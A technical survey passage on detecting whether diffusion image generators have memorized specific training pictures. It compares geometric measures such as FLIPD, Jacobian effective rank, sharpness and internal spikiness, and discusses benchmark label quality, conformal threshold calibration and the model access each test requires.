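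X-rays make the test harder because they resemble one another. In the formula for the ideal denoiser, if the distances between pictures are halved, q must fall to a quarter of its value to keep the same guarantee. But at such low noise, a good denoiser may restore an X-ray it has never seen. The hospital should therefore run the same cycles on held-out X-rays and look for amplitudes at which the held-out X-rays change but the model still restores the patient's X-ray each time.

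## Measuring the shape of the learned distribution around the picture

A memorized picture can survive repeated noise because the denoiser pulls nearby images back towards it from every direction. A tester can measure this pull without running the sampler by checking how the denoiser's output changes when its input changes slightly.

The model's learned distribution gives every possible image a probability density. If the model has not memorized a particular photograph of a street, many slightly different images have a similar density, because the model could also have generated the street with a darker sky or with the car further to the left. A memorized photograph sits on an isolated peak, where the density falls steeply in almost every direction.

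A peak can be sharp even if it holds very little of the model's total probability. A picture that turns up once in a billion samples can have as sharp a peak as one that turns up once in ten. Measuring the local shape could therefore reveal memorized pictures that random sampling would almost never produce.

### Counting the directions of variation

*A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) describes this shape by its local intrinsic dimension (LID). The LID of a picture is the number of independent directions in which it can change slightly and still be a picture that the distribution could produce. Each independent constraint removes one direction, so a CIFAR-10 picture, which consists of 3,072 numbers, has an LID of 72 if 3,000 such constraints hold around it. If the model can produce only that exact picture, its LID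 is 0.

A picture has a local intrinsic dimension (LID) under the model and an LID under the true distribution that the training data came from. Ross and colleagues call memorization overfitting-driven when the model's LID is lower than the true one, and data-driven when the true LID is itself low and the model has learned it correctly.

An experiment with points in a plane illustrates both kinds of memorization. The true distribution was a circle plus a single point at its centre, and one of the 100 training points happened to lie alone on a stretch of the circle. The trained model overfitted by making near-exact copies of that lone point, although the true distribution allowed variation along the circle. The model also produced the centre point repeatedly, but this was correct because the true distribution allowed no variation there.

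Memorization of duplicated pictures counts as data-driven in this scheme. If the data collection process can return exactly the same picture twice, the true LID at that picture is 0, and a model that fits the data perfectly will copy it. Ross and colleagues point out that comparing training and test likelihoods can't reveal this kind of memorization.

*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) classifies duplication differently, as a bias in how the data were sampled. It reserves the data-driven category for structure that naturally varies little, which it does not regard as undesirable memorization. This suits the image owner better, because a photograph that the model copies due to its many duplicates on the web is still memorized in the sense that matters to its owner, which is probably not true of a plain blue sky.

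A low LID above 0 can indicate partial copying. Stable Diffusion returns some training pictures with the same layout but different colours or textures, so a few directions of variation remain. *Losing dimensions* (2024) proposes that models memorize gradually, fixing the most salient features first and finer details later. A tester who finds a low LID may therefore have found a memorized composition, and still has to check whether the model can produce a near-exact copy.

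### Estimating the dimension with FLIPD

In a real model, the number of directions has to be inferred from how the density changes with noise, because nobody can count them one by one. Suppose all possible pictures lay on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. Noise spreads probability away from the sheet in one direction, so doubling the noise halves the density on the sheet. Around a line, noise spreads probability in two directions, and the density falls to a quarter. Around a single point, it spreads in three, and the density falls to an eighth. In general, doubling a small amount of noise divides the density by 2 to the power d − LID, where d is the number of values that make up the picture.

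FLIPD, an estimator that Kamkari and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes this rate of change from the score s and the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives of the log-density:

FLIPD(x) = d + (1 − aₜ) · (tr H + ‖s‖²)

The trace, tr H, adds up the curvature in d perpendicular directions. The tester evaluates both terms at a time step close to 0 and at the point √aₜ · x, which is the picture scaled as in the mixing equation but without added noise. On an isolated peak, the curvature is −1/(1 − aₜ) in every direction and the score is zero, so FLIPD gives d − d = 0. If the picture can vary freely in 72 directions, the curvature in those directions is about zero and FLIPD gives 72.

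The full Hessian of Stable Diffusion's latent code would have about 268 million entries, but its trace is easy to estimate. The program draws a vector z of random +1s and −1s, computes H·z by differentiating through the denoiser, and takes the dot product with z. On average, the result equals the trace. Ross and colleagues used one random vector per picture in their largest experiments.

An older method, the normal-bundle estimator, adds light noise to the picture many times and collects the model's score for each noisy version. The scores point back towards the surface on which the model's pictures lie, so the number of independent directions among them is d − LID, where d is the number of values in the picture and LID is the local intrinsic dimension. The method needs about 4d noisy versions, or 12,288 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which rules it out for large models.

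### What the dimension revealed about real pictures

Ross and colleagues generated 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model and another 50,000 with a generative adversarial network. They shortlisted possible copies by SSCD and rescaled distance, then labelled them by eye as exact copies, partial copies or neither. The copies generally had a lower local intrinsic dimension (LID) under the model than the other images.

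They also estimated the true LID from the training data, by counting the directions in which a picture's 100 nearest neighbours vary. This estimate was low for the exact copies, which suggests data-driven memorization. For the partial copies, the estimate was ordinary but the model's LID was low, which suggests overfitting. A hundred neighbours can vary in at most about a hundred directions, so these estimates can rank pictures but are not on the same scale as the model's LID.

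The second experiment is closest to the image owner's case. It compared 86 training pictures that Stable Diffusion v1.5 is known to reproduce with 4,000 photographs from two web collections and 251 pictures from Tuxemon, a monster-catching video game. FLIPD gave the memorized pictures relatively low values even without their captions. The gap between the model's predictions with and without the caption seemed to separate the groups more clearly, but an owner without the caption can't compute it.

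The evidence is a set of histograms, so it doesn't show how many memorized pictures FLIPD would catch at a low false-positive rate. Some FLIPD values were also negative, which is impossible for a count of directions. Ross and colleagues cite earlier work showing that FLIPD still ranks pictures correctly, so a tester can compare its values but shouldn't read them as literal dimensions.

### Sharpness

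LID depends only on the number of directions in which the density is constrained, while sharpness also depends on how steeply the density falls. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon, Kim and No, 2024) measures sharpness by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which are the curvatures along its principal directions. A large negative eigenvalue means the density drops quickly on both sides along that direction.

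The score provides a way to measure sharpness without computing the eigenvalues. For a Gaussian density with eigenvalues λᵢ, averaged over points drawn from it,

average of ‖s‖² = Σ |λᵢ|

average of ‖H·s‖² = Σ |λᵢ|³

Suppose one density has curvatures of 4, 4 and 4, and another has 10, 1 and 1. Both sum to 12, so the first measure is the same for both. The sums of the cubes are 192 and 1,002, so the second measure responds much more strongly to a few very sharp directions.

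The gap between predictions with and without a prompt works as a detector because it roughly measures how much the prompt sharpens the density. Jeon and colleagues improve on it by also using the Hessian, which lets them detect the sharpening at the very start of generation. Asthana and Belagiannis found that the curvatures are almost equal at high noise, so their cubes matter less there.

A tester who has a picture but no prompt would have to use the plain score and Hessian instead of the differences. The score is zero at the top of a peak, however sharp the peak is, so the tester has to evaluate it at noisy versions of the picture.

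### Jacobian Effective Rank

Jaziri and colleagues measure how evenly the curvature is spread across directions, regardless of its overall size. They start from the denoiser's Jacobian J, a table of how much each number in the predicted noise changes when each number in the input changes. For an ideal denoiser, J equals −√(1 − aₜ) times the Hessian H, so the two contain the same information.

The singular values σᵢ of J give the strength of the response in different directions. From these, the effective rank is

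effective rank = (Σ σᵢ)² / Σ σᵢ²

If the singular values are 1, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 4²/4 = 4, because all four directions count equally. If they are 10, 1, 1 and 1, it is 13²/103, or about 1.64, because one direction dominates. Doubling every singular value does not change the effective rank.

Computing all the singular values takes too long for routine use. Jaziri and colleagues found that near the end of generation J is almost symmetric and its eigenvalues nearly all have the same sign, in which case the sum of the singular values is close to the trace. Their Jacobian Effective Rank (JER) therefore needs only random vectors z of +1s and −1s. For each one, the program computes q = Jᵀz and then

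JER = (average of z·q)² / average of ‖q‖²

with the result set to zero if the average of z·q has the wrong sign. Take a diagonal J with 10, 1, 1 and 1 on the diagonal, and let z be (1, −1, 1, −1). Then q is (10, −1, 1, −1), z·q is 13 and ‖q‖² is 103, which gives 1.64 again. When J isn't diagonal, the answer varies with z, but Jaziri and colleagues used only two vectors for DDIM. In a check on 128 inputs, the version with the exact trace ranked them almost exactly as the true effective rank did, with a rank correlation of 0.994.

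A high JER and a low LID both indicate memorization. They agree because LID counts the free directions and JER counts the constrained ones. If the denoiser responds equally in every constrained direction and not at all in the free ones, JER is exactly d − LID.

### Why the signal reverses with the noise level

At high noise, the singular values are all close to 1 and the effective rank is high for every image. As the noise falls, they all grow, but the largest grows fastest, so the response concentrates in one direction. Near the end, the others catch up and the effective rank recovers. Jaziri and colleagues found this pattern in every image their face model generated, but when the result was a copy, the response concentrated earlier and the effective rank recovered much further.

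The recovery follows from how certain the denoiser is about the clean picture. Let v be the variance that remains in one direction once the denoiser has the noisy image. For an ideal denoiser, the response in that direction is

(1 − aₜ · v / (1 − aₜ)) / √(1 − aₜ)

When aₜ is almost 0, the term with v hardly matters, and the values are nearly the same in every direction. At medium noise, the denoiser has determined some features but not others, so the values differ. If only one memorized picture is possible at the end of denoising, v is zero in every direction and the values become equal again. For a new image, some details can still vary, so the values stay unequal.

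This account explains the spread and the recovery, but not the observation that a single direction dominates so strongly. There is good evidence that the direction matters, though. Jaziri and colleagues cut copying from 51.6% to 7.6% by reversing the denoiser's contribution along the leading direction. When they instead turned each step by the same angle in a random direction, copying was still 50.8%.

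A tester therefore has to fix the noise level before interpreting the score. A low effective rank points to memorization in the middle of the process, while a high effective rank points to it at the low noise levels where JER operates. Averaging over both could cancel the signal.

Results that seem to contradict each other can also come from using different Jacobians. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, report that the Jacobian has a noticeably low rank around memorized images. They differentiate the estimate of the clean picture, however, and by the mixing equation

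Jacobian of the clean estimate = (I − √(1 − aₜ) · J) / √aₜ

where I is the identity matrix. If the denoiser returns the same memorized picture whatever the small change in its input, the left side is zero, and J is I / √(1 − aₜ), which has the highest possible effective rank.

### How well the geometric measures detected copies

Jaziri and colleagues compared JER with other measures on the model trained on 4,096 small grey photographs of faces. They also trained a rectified-flow model, a related generator that learns the velocity for moving from noise to a picture. For each model, they generated 1,000 images to set the detectors' thresholds and another 1,000 to test the detectors. About a third of the DDIM test images were copies.

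| Measure | AUC, DDIM | AUC, rectified flow | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIPD | 0.845 | 0.720 | 0.04 seconds |
| Normal bundle | 0.902 | 0.760 | 0.9 seconds |
| Size of the score | 0.860 | 0.783 | 0.01 seconds |
| Recovery of the rank during generation | 0.823 | 0.912 | about 40 seconds |
| JER | 0.956 | 0.870 | 0.06–0.07 seconds |

With DDIM, JER was the most accurate measure. At the threshold chosen beforehand, it caught 90% of the copies and wrongly flagged 11% of the other images. With rectified flow, JER caught only 40% of the copies and wrongly flagged about 7% of the other images. The slow measure that follows the whole generation did better.

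JER's advantage over FLIPD also depends on how far training has gone. When 7.7% of the DDIM model's images were copies, JER had an AUC of 0.940 and FLIPD 0.802. When 52.9% were copies, JER had 0.957 and FLIPD 0.922. FLIPD may work best on models that have memorized heavily.

JER's AUC fell to 0.712 on Stable Diffusion v1.4, where the task was to distinguish known memorized prompts from other prompts. In this test, the text encoder ignored the padding that brings every prompt up to a standard length. When the encoder used the padding, the AUC rose to 0.974. Jaziri and colleagues regard the lower figure as the more conservative evidence, because the padding can carry information about how the prompts were written that has little to do with copying.

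FLIPD did no better than guessing in the first setting, with an AUC of 0.494. This is consistent with its success on the 86 training pictures, because there it measured the density around the pictures themselves rather than classifying prompts.

### Spiky internal representations

Memorization can also leave a mark inside the network. Zhang and colleagues study a very small denoiser with one hidden layer:

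f(x) = W₂ · h(x), where h(x) = [W₁ᵀx]₊

The brackets with the plus sign replace negative numbers with zero. The list h(x) is the network's internal representation of the picture. Zhang and colleagues prove that if there are at least as many hidden units as training pictures, and the pictures are different enough from one another, training has a solution in which each picture has its own column of the weights. A noisy version of a picture then strongly activates that picture's unit and barely activates the others, so the representation is spiky. When there are many more pictures than units, the columns instead represent patterns that many pictures share, and the activity is spread more evenly.

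Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on five photographs of faces, and the photographs appeared in its weights. When they used 10,000 photographs, the weights showed general features of faces. Real training sets have many examples of some kinds of picture and few of others, so the researchers expect a single model to store pictures where examples are sparse and generalize where they are abundant. They report that much larger networks, including Stable Diffusion v1.4, also form spiky representations when they memorize and balanced ones when they generalize, and they use this difference to detect memorization without prompts.

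Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measure spikiness with a simple number. They take the largest value in each channel of one layer's output and compute the standard deviation of these values. The result is about 3.5 for four channels with maxima of 8, 0, 0 and 0, and about 0.7 for maxima of 3, 2, 2 and 1, which have the same average. They track this number and the trace of a Jacobian as a CIFAR-10 model generates each image, and use both to flag memorization at a controlled false-positive rate.

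Unlike FLIPD and JER, spikiness requires no derivatives, only access to the network's internal layers. But the tester has to choose the layer and the noise level, and the theorem about the small network doesn't determine which to use in a large one.

### Confusing simple pictures with memorized ones

A plain picture can have a low LID without being memorized, a weakness LID shares with Hasegawa and Yasuda's volume measure. A picture of a clear sky can change in only a few ways, such as becoming a little darker or paler, and still look like a clear sky, so its LID is low under a good model even if the model never trained on it.

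Ross and colleagues found in their CIFAR-10 experiment that the images with the lowest LID from the adversarial network were the simplest ones, not necessarily copies. Since simple images compress well, they tried dividing each LID by the size of the image as a compressed PNG file. Suppose a sky has a LID of 50 and compresses to 500 bytes, while a memorized car has a LID of 80 and compresses to 2,000 bytes. After the division, the sky scores 0.10 and the car 0.04, so the car now looks more memorized. On the real images, this adjustment brought memorized cars to the top of the ranking but only slightly improved the overall separation between memorized images and the rest.

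The correction doesn't work directly on negative FLIPD values, because dividing a negative number by a larger file size moves it closer to zero and makes a complex picture look less memorized. File size also doesn't reflect constraints that a compression program can't detect. A chest X-ray may need a large file because of its fine grain, even though anatomy strictly limits where the ribs and heart can be.

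Ross and colleagues argue that the simplicity of some pictures did not distort their Stable Diffusion results, because the Tuxemon pictures were simpler than the memorized photographs and still had higher FLIPD values. This supports their argument but does not settle it. FLIPD is valid only for pictures that the model could produce, and its last term, ‖s‖², grows when a picture lies away from the regions where the model assigns high probability. The Tuxemon pictures may therefore have scored high because they were unusual for the model.

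JER depends on the number of constrained directions but not on the overall size of the curvature, so simple pictures could also raise it. As with InvMM, the hospital could rule out simplicity as the cause by comparing models trained with and without the X-ray.

### From generated images to a given picture

Most of these experiments did not begin with a picture whose memorization was in question.

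| Model | Measure | What the tester started from |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 diffusion model | Normal bundle | Generated images |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | FLIPD | Given training pictures |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2.0 | Sharpness with the Hessian | Prompts |
| Models of 4,096 faces | JER, FLIPD, normal bundle | Generated images |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | JER, FLIPD | Prompts |
| CIFAR-10 diffusion model | Spikiness, trace of a Jacobian | Generated images |

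JER looks easy to adapt because its standard version already works from a finished image. It turns that image into a slightly noisy-looking input, without drawing random noise, and examines the denoiser at that input. A tester could replace the generated image with the target picture.

However, a generated copy is already at a peak of the density, while a picture supplied for testing may only be near one. Suppose an ideal denoiser has memorized the hospital's training set, and the tester queries an unseen X-ray y that resembles a training X-ray x. At low noise, the denoiser treats y as a noisy version of x and returns x. Its Jacobian is the same at y as at x, so JER is as high for the unseen X-ray as for the memorized one. FLIPD distinguishes them in this case, giving 0 at x and aₜ · ‖y − x‖² / (1 − aₜ) at y, which is 900 if the two are 10 apart and aₜ is 0.9.

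As with cyclic denoising, the tester should check that the model restores the target and not another training picture. This takes almost no extra work, because the denoiser's output for the same query already estimates the clean picture. A match makes the high JER stronger evidence but doesn't prove memorization. The same precaution applies to spikiness, since an unseen picture can activate the unit that stores a similar training picture.

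Measures computed over a whole generation need a larger change, because the model did not generate the picture being tested. The tester can add random noise to the picture at each level and average over several draws, or use inversion to compute a path from the picture to noise. Both methods differ from the conditions under which researchers tested these measures, so the published thresholds would no longer apply. The hospital would have to set new ones using held-out X-rays.

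In a text-to-image model, the LID also depends on the prompt. Ross and colleagues prove that adding a condition, such as a caption, never raises the true LID, because it adds constraints. A picture that the model ties closely to its caption could therefore have an ordinary LID when the prompt is empty. The 86 pictures in their experiment were detectable without captions, but the model reproduces all of them closely, and less strongly memorized pictures may be harder to detect.

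## How far the reported detection results can be trusted

To test a detector, researchers need pictures that the model has definitely memorized. They usually find these by generating images and checking which training pictures reappear. The memorized CIFAR-10 pictures that Ma and colleagues used were identified from a million generated images. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, the Ma and Jiang teams both built on Ryan Webster's 2023 search for copies.

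High scores on these pictures show that a detector can recognize the memorized pictures that sampling finds. But testers need a detector mostly for the memorized pictures that sampling misses. If a generator reproduces a picture once in 100 million samples, there is only a 1% chance that the picture will appear in a million samples. It will almost certainly be labeled "non-memorized", and a detector that correctly flags it will be scored as raising a false alarm.

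### Planting pictures that sampling misses

Researchers can avoid this by controlling what the model trains on. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, trained two models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and added pictures from four other collections. One model got 36 pictures from each collection, the other got a different 36, and 100 from each went to neither. Each added picture appeared between 1 and 32 times in the training data.

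Their detector sets the denoiser D to one noise level σ, gives it the clean picture, and repeatedly feeds the result back in:

xₖ₊₁ = D(xₖ, σ)

The detection score, called the critical scale, is the highest σ at which the result stays close to the picture for a fixed number of rounds.

In 100,000 samples from each model, an added picture turned up only if it had appeared about eight or more times in training. The table shows how many of the other added pictures the detector still flagged. For each collection, López Amado and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the pictures that neither model had trained on.

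| Collection | Share of never-sampled pictures flagged |
|---|---|
| Coloured handwritten digits | 88.2% |
| Photographed digits | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 25.6% |
| Photographs of other kinds of object | 22.0% |

The detector did best on pictures that least resembled the rest of the training set, as the theory predicts. Suppose a picture makes up a small share θ of the training data and its only neighbour is at distance d. For an ideal denoiser, the critical scale is then roughly d / √(2 ln(1/θ)). Increasing the picture's share from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 doubles the regeneration probability but raises the critical scale by only about 4%. Doubling d doubles the critical scale without changing the regeneration probability.

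This is the best available evidence that a detector can find something that sampling misses, but the labels show only which pictures each model trained on. A photograph that appeared once, as a hospital's X-ray normally would, may have left no recoverable copy, so the detector may have been right not to flag some of the pictures counted as misses. In another experiment by López Amado and colleagues, pictures that appeared once in the full CIFAR-10 training set had a median critical scale of 0.142, against 0.137 for held-out pictures. For pictures with eight or more copies, the medians were above 1.

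### Doubtful labels and missing middle cases

The standard list of memorized prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.4 is less reliable than its wide use suggests. Webster released 500 candidates and sorted 345 of them by type of copying, with only 86 in the category for near-exact copies of the training picture paired with the prompt. Researchers usually treat all 500 as memorized. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, point out that some reproduce a picture only from particular starting noises, some give badly degraded images, and others seem to match the wrong training picture.

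Kim and No enlarged this group to 458 prompts by adding some from MemBench, a bigger collection. They accepted a prompt only if all ten images they generated from it had an SSCD similarity of at least 0.5 to the same training picture. This rule excludes doubtful cases, but also any picture that the model copies only some of the time, so a detector's results will probably look better on the filtered list.

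The number of prompts also overstates the number of separate pictures. MemBench has 3,000 prompts, but *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) could retrieve the source pictures for only 1,826 of them, and those prompts shared 61 pictures. Only 39 of the generated images (2.1%) were pixel-level copies, and they came from five pictures. Most of the others repeated a layout. Conversely, *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2025) generated 20 images per prompt and found that the images from a single prompt could match up to 17 different training pictures.

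Leaving out intermediate cases makes the test easier still. The best results for IIP come from comparing close copies with pictures that the model hardly resembles at all, and its detection rate fell when Jiang and colleagues included looser copies. If each larger set contained the smaller one and the threshold stayed the same, their figures imply these rates for each band:

| SSCD similarity of the model's output | Pictures | Share flagged at a 1% FPR |
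|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 152 | 98.7% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 591 | about 72% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 883 | about 62% |
| 0.15 to 0.4 | none tested | unknown |

The detector flagged 62% of the pictures in that band, and whether that is a good result depends on the definition of memorization. If partial copies count as memorized, the detector missed 38% of the pictures, but if only near-exact copies count, that 62% is a false positive rate, far above the advertised 1%.

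The choice of non-memorized examples can also make a detector look more specific than it is. López Amado and colleagues tested a detector that measures the gap between the model's predictions with and without the caption. It separated 70 pictures that Stable Diffusion v1.4 copies closely from 94 ordinary training pictures with an AUC of 0.999. They then shuffled the captions among the memorized pictures, so that each picture was paired with a caption that makes the model reproduce a different one. The AUC for telling the true pairs from the shuffled ones was only 0.606, because the gap depends on the caption and hardly at all on the picture. A detector that compares the critical scale with and without the caption reached 0.908.

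The two groups may also contain different kinds of picture. Jiang et al. and López Amado et al. both took ordinary training pictures from a collection that draws on web images selected for visual appeal, while many of the known memorized pictures are shop photographs. A detector could therefore separate the groups partly by genre. *The Null Is the Hard Part* tries to prevent this by choosing its 2,480 comparison pictures from those with the most frequently duplicated captions, because such pictures tend to be of the same genre as the memorized ones.

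### Rare cases and small test sets

The proportion of memorized pictures in practice is very different from the proportion in the tests. Suppose a hospital's generator has memorized 10 of its 10,000 training X-rays, and a detector performs as well on them as IIP did on web pictures, with a TPR of 98.7% at a 1% FPR. It will flag about 10 memorized X-rays and about 100 of the other 9,990, so only about one in eleven flagged X-rays will be memorized.

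The hospital could still use the detector to narrow 10,000 X-rays to 110 for slower tests. But the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the flagged X-rays to be memorized. A tester would need to run the detector on about 3,000 non-memorized pictures with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, and Jiang and colleagues had 1,200 in each comparison.

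Other tests are much smaller. Ma and colleagues had only 50 ordinary pictures for Stable Diffusion. Even one false alarm would have exceeded the 1% limit, so the threshold had to exclude all 50. Zero false alarms in 50 attempts is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 6%. At that rate, a hospital checking 10,000 X-rays could get nearly 600 false alarms.

The detection rate is also uncertain. InvMM caught 64 of the 76 memorized pictures (84.2%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 91%. With samples this small, a difference of a few percentage points between two detectors is little evidence that one is better, unless both were tested on the same pictures.

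### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms, whatever the detector measures. The tester scores n non-memorized examples, called the calibration set, and sorts the scores. For a target rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The new example must be exchangeable with the calibration set, which means that only chance determines which of the n + 1 examples is the new one. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank, so

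chance of a false alarm ≤ (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 19 calibration examples and α = 0.05, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest calibration score. A twentieth example has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it.

Jing and colleagues applied this to an unconditional CIFAR-10 model whose training data included 50 extra copies of each of 100 pictures, so that the model would copy often. They wanted to raise an alarm while an image was still forming, at any of the sampler's 18 steps. Checking at every step increases the chance of a false alarm. If the 18 checks were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, 60% of harmless generations would trigger at least one false alarm.

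At each step, a small neural network computes a memorization score from the measurements so far, which are either the trace of a Jacobian or the spikiness of an internal layer. Jing and colleagues compared three ways of setting the threshold for this score. Fixed-time calibration checks the score only at one step chosen beforehand. Bonferroni calibration checks every step but allows each one only an eighteenth of the total false-alarm rate, or about 0.28%. Trajectory-level calibration sets a single threshold from the highest score that each calibration generation reaches at any step.

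The calibration set contained 383 generations. At α = 0.05, Bonferroni calibration needs at least 359, while trajectory-level calibration needs only 19. The results in the table are averages over five random splits of the data.

| Measurement | Calibration | False alarms | Memorized generations caught | Average noise level at the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of a Jacobian | Bonferroni | 2.1% | 99.4% | 5.3 |
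| Trace of a Jacobian | Trajectory-level | 4.4% | 99.8% | 5.4 |
| Spikiness | Bonferroni | 1.7% | 99.4% | 4.9 |
| Spikiness | Trajectory-level | 5.0% | 99.6% | 7.7 |

The noise level falls from 80 to 0.002 during generation, so a decision at a higher noise level comes earlier. Bonferroni calibration is stricter than necessary because scores at neighbouring steps tend to rise together, and their false alarms overlap. Fixed-time calibration could catch as many copies only if the decision came later in generation.

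The guarantee covers a minority of the model's generations. Jing and colleagues called a generation memorized if its SSCD similarity to some training picture was above 0.9, and non-memorized if it was below 0.5. Of 25,000 generations, 2,881 were memorized and 5,104 were non-memorized. They excluded the 17,015 in between (68%) and claim no guarantee for them. Because SSCD often gives two different CIFAR-10 pictures a similarity above 0.5, many of the excluded images were probably not copies of training pictures.

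The 449 memorized generations in the test set may also be copies of far fewer pictures. Jing and colleagues kept all the copies of one picture in the same part of the data, so if nearly all the copies came from the 100 duplicated pictures, those 449 would represent only about 16 of them.

The limit of α on the false-alarm rate also applies on average over the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. With only 19 examples, an unlucky draw could give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate as high as 15%.

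### Calibrating a test of one owner's picture

Jing and colleagues' detector tests a generation in progress, so an owner can't use it to find out whether the model has memorized a given photograph. *Conf-Gen* (2026) also gives a conformal guarantee about outputs. Its method is meant to generate images that are not memorized, and people judge which of the generated images are copies.

An owner could calibrate a picture-level detector in the same way, by scoring the photograph along with n comparable photographs that the model has not memorized:

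p = (1 + number of comparison pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If the photograph scores higher than all of 99 comparison pictures, p is 1%. To reach 0.1%, the owner would need 999.

Finding suitable comparison pictures is harder than doing the calculation. A photographer could use unpublished work, which the model can't have trained on, but the published photograph may be sharper or more heavily compressed than the rest. *The Null Is the Hard Part* reports this problem in its test of a whole model. Three of its statistics showed no mismatch between the comparison pictures and the memorized ones, but the paper warns that this does not validate the assumption that the two sets are comparable, and a more sensitive statistic did show a mismatch.

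The hospital has an easier task because it can set aside X-rays at random before training. If training on an X-ray has no effect on its score, the X-ray is exchangeable with those set aside. However, a high score would be evidence only that the model trained on the X-ray, not that it memorized it. To calibrate for memorization, the hospital would need X-rays that the model trained on but did not memorize, and it would have to identify those by sampling or with another detector.

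Even when the overall false alarm rate is correct, the rate for one kind of picture can be much higher. If plain skies make up a tenth of the comparison pictures and account for all the false alarms, an overall rate of 5% means a rate of 50% for skies.

Language model researchers have reached the same requirement. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a model can sometimes produce a passage word for word because it is predictable. The paper therefore uses similar text from outside the training data to set how probable a passage must be before its appearance counts as evidence of memorization.

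### What access each test requires

Many of these detectors need access that commercial services don't give, so the owner of a photograph can't use them to check whether such a service trained on it. Anyone who can download a model's weights has all the access listed in the table except to the original training data and training program.

| Test | Access to the model | Caption for the picture | Works without prompts | Action before training |
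|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating and comparing images | Outputs only | Usually needed for text-to-image models | Yes | None |
| SD-MIA | Outputs only | Needed, but another model can write it | No | None |
| Gap between predictions | Denoiser's predictions | Needed | No | None |
| Training loss, SecMI and PIA | Denoiser's predictions | Helps greatly for text-to-image models | Yes | None |
| Comparison with a model trained without the picture | Training data and program | Needed if the model trains on captions | Yes | None, but requires retraining |
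| InvMM | Gradients through the denoiser | Not needed | Yes | None |
| Filling in a hidden part | Control of the sampler | Seemed necessary for SDXL | Yes | None |
| SolidMark | Control of the sampler | Used if the model takes prompts | Yes, but not yet shown to detect anything | Add a random key |
| IIP | Gradients and control of the sampler | Not needed | No | None |
| Cyclic denoising | Control of the sampler | Not needed | Yes | None |
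| Critical scale | Denoiser's predictions | Used with Stable Diffusion | Yes | None |
| FLIPD and JER | Gradients through the denoiser | Not needed, but may help | Yes | None |
| Spikiness | Internal layers | Not needed | Yes | None |

Some services let users upload a picture and ask for a variation of it, which gives outsiders a little more evidence. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) used this feature to look for signs that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney v6 had trained on particular pictures. It reports that the variations resembled the uploaded picture more closely when the model had trained on it. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, it compared 74 training pictures that the model was already known to copy with 74 others with similar content.

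An outsider would also need comparison pictures here, because a close match could be evidence for or against memorization, depending on how the service handles the prompt. IIP treats a poor restoration, not a close match, as the sign of memorization.

### Newer models

Most published evidence on detecting memorized pictures comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 2022 model, and from models trained on small collections such as CIFAR-10 and photographs of celebrities. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (November 2026) still evaluated a method for suppressing copies on the usual 500 prompts for v1.4 and 219 for v2.0. Kim and No note that researchers have not systematically examined the recent generators Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX for memorization.

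The main obstacle is that nobody has published a list of pictures these models have memorized. Di and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 3 the 500 prompts from v1.4 and found little copying in 2,500 images, but they acknowledge that the newer model may have memorized different pictures under different prompts. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) found fragments in Stable Diffusion 3.5, such as a person in a particular pose, and traced them to pictures v1.4 had memorized. It warns that a model may have memorized pictures even when reconstruction fails.

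Results from Stable Diffusion v1.4 may not carry over to other models, because Kim and No trace much of its copying to how it handles short prompts. The text encoder has 77 positions and fills the unused ones by repeating the marker for the end of the text. The embedding of that marker summarizes the whole prompt, so the denoiser receives the summary many times. All previously reported memorized prompts were shorter than 40 tokens. Stable Diffusion v2.1 fills the unused positions differently and makes far fewer exact copies, although its developers also removed duplicates from the training data.

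Some detectors appear to depend on such details more than others. The distance measure in IIP worked about as well on v2.1 as on v1.4, but on v2.1 the gap measure detected only 32.1% of the memorized pictures at a 1% FPR, well under half its rate on v1.4.

There has been little work on rectified-flow models, which include Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. In the tests by Jaziri and colleagues, JER missed most of the copies from a small rectified-flow model. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) ran membership tests on such models using three datasets. One of the tests corrects for the complexity of the picture. Membership in the training set was easiest to detect halfway along the path from noise to picture. Rao and Moyer did not start from pictures that the models were known to copy.

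The 698 pictures that *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* recovered from VAR-d30 could serve as such a list for one newer kind of generator, but most of the detectors in the table need a diffusion denoiser, which VAR-d30 lacks. For SDXL, *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) created its own test cases by fine-tuning the model on 51 of Webster's prompts and pictures. A tester can do the same with any model whose weights are available. But a picture a model has just been fine-tuned on may be much easier to detect than one that appeared a few times among hundreds of millions of others in its original training data.
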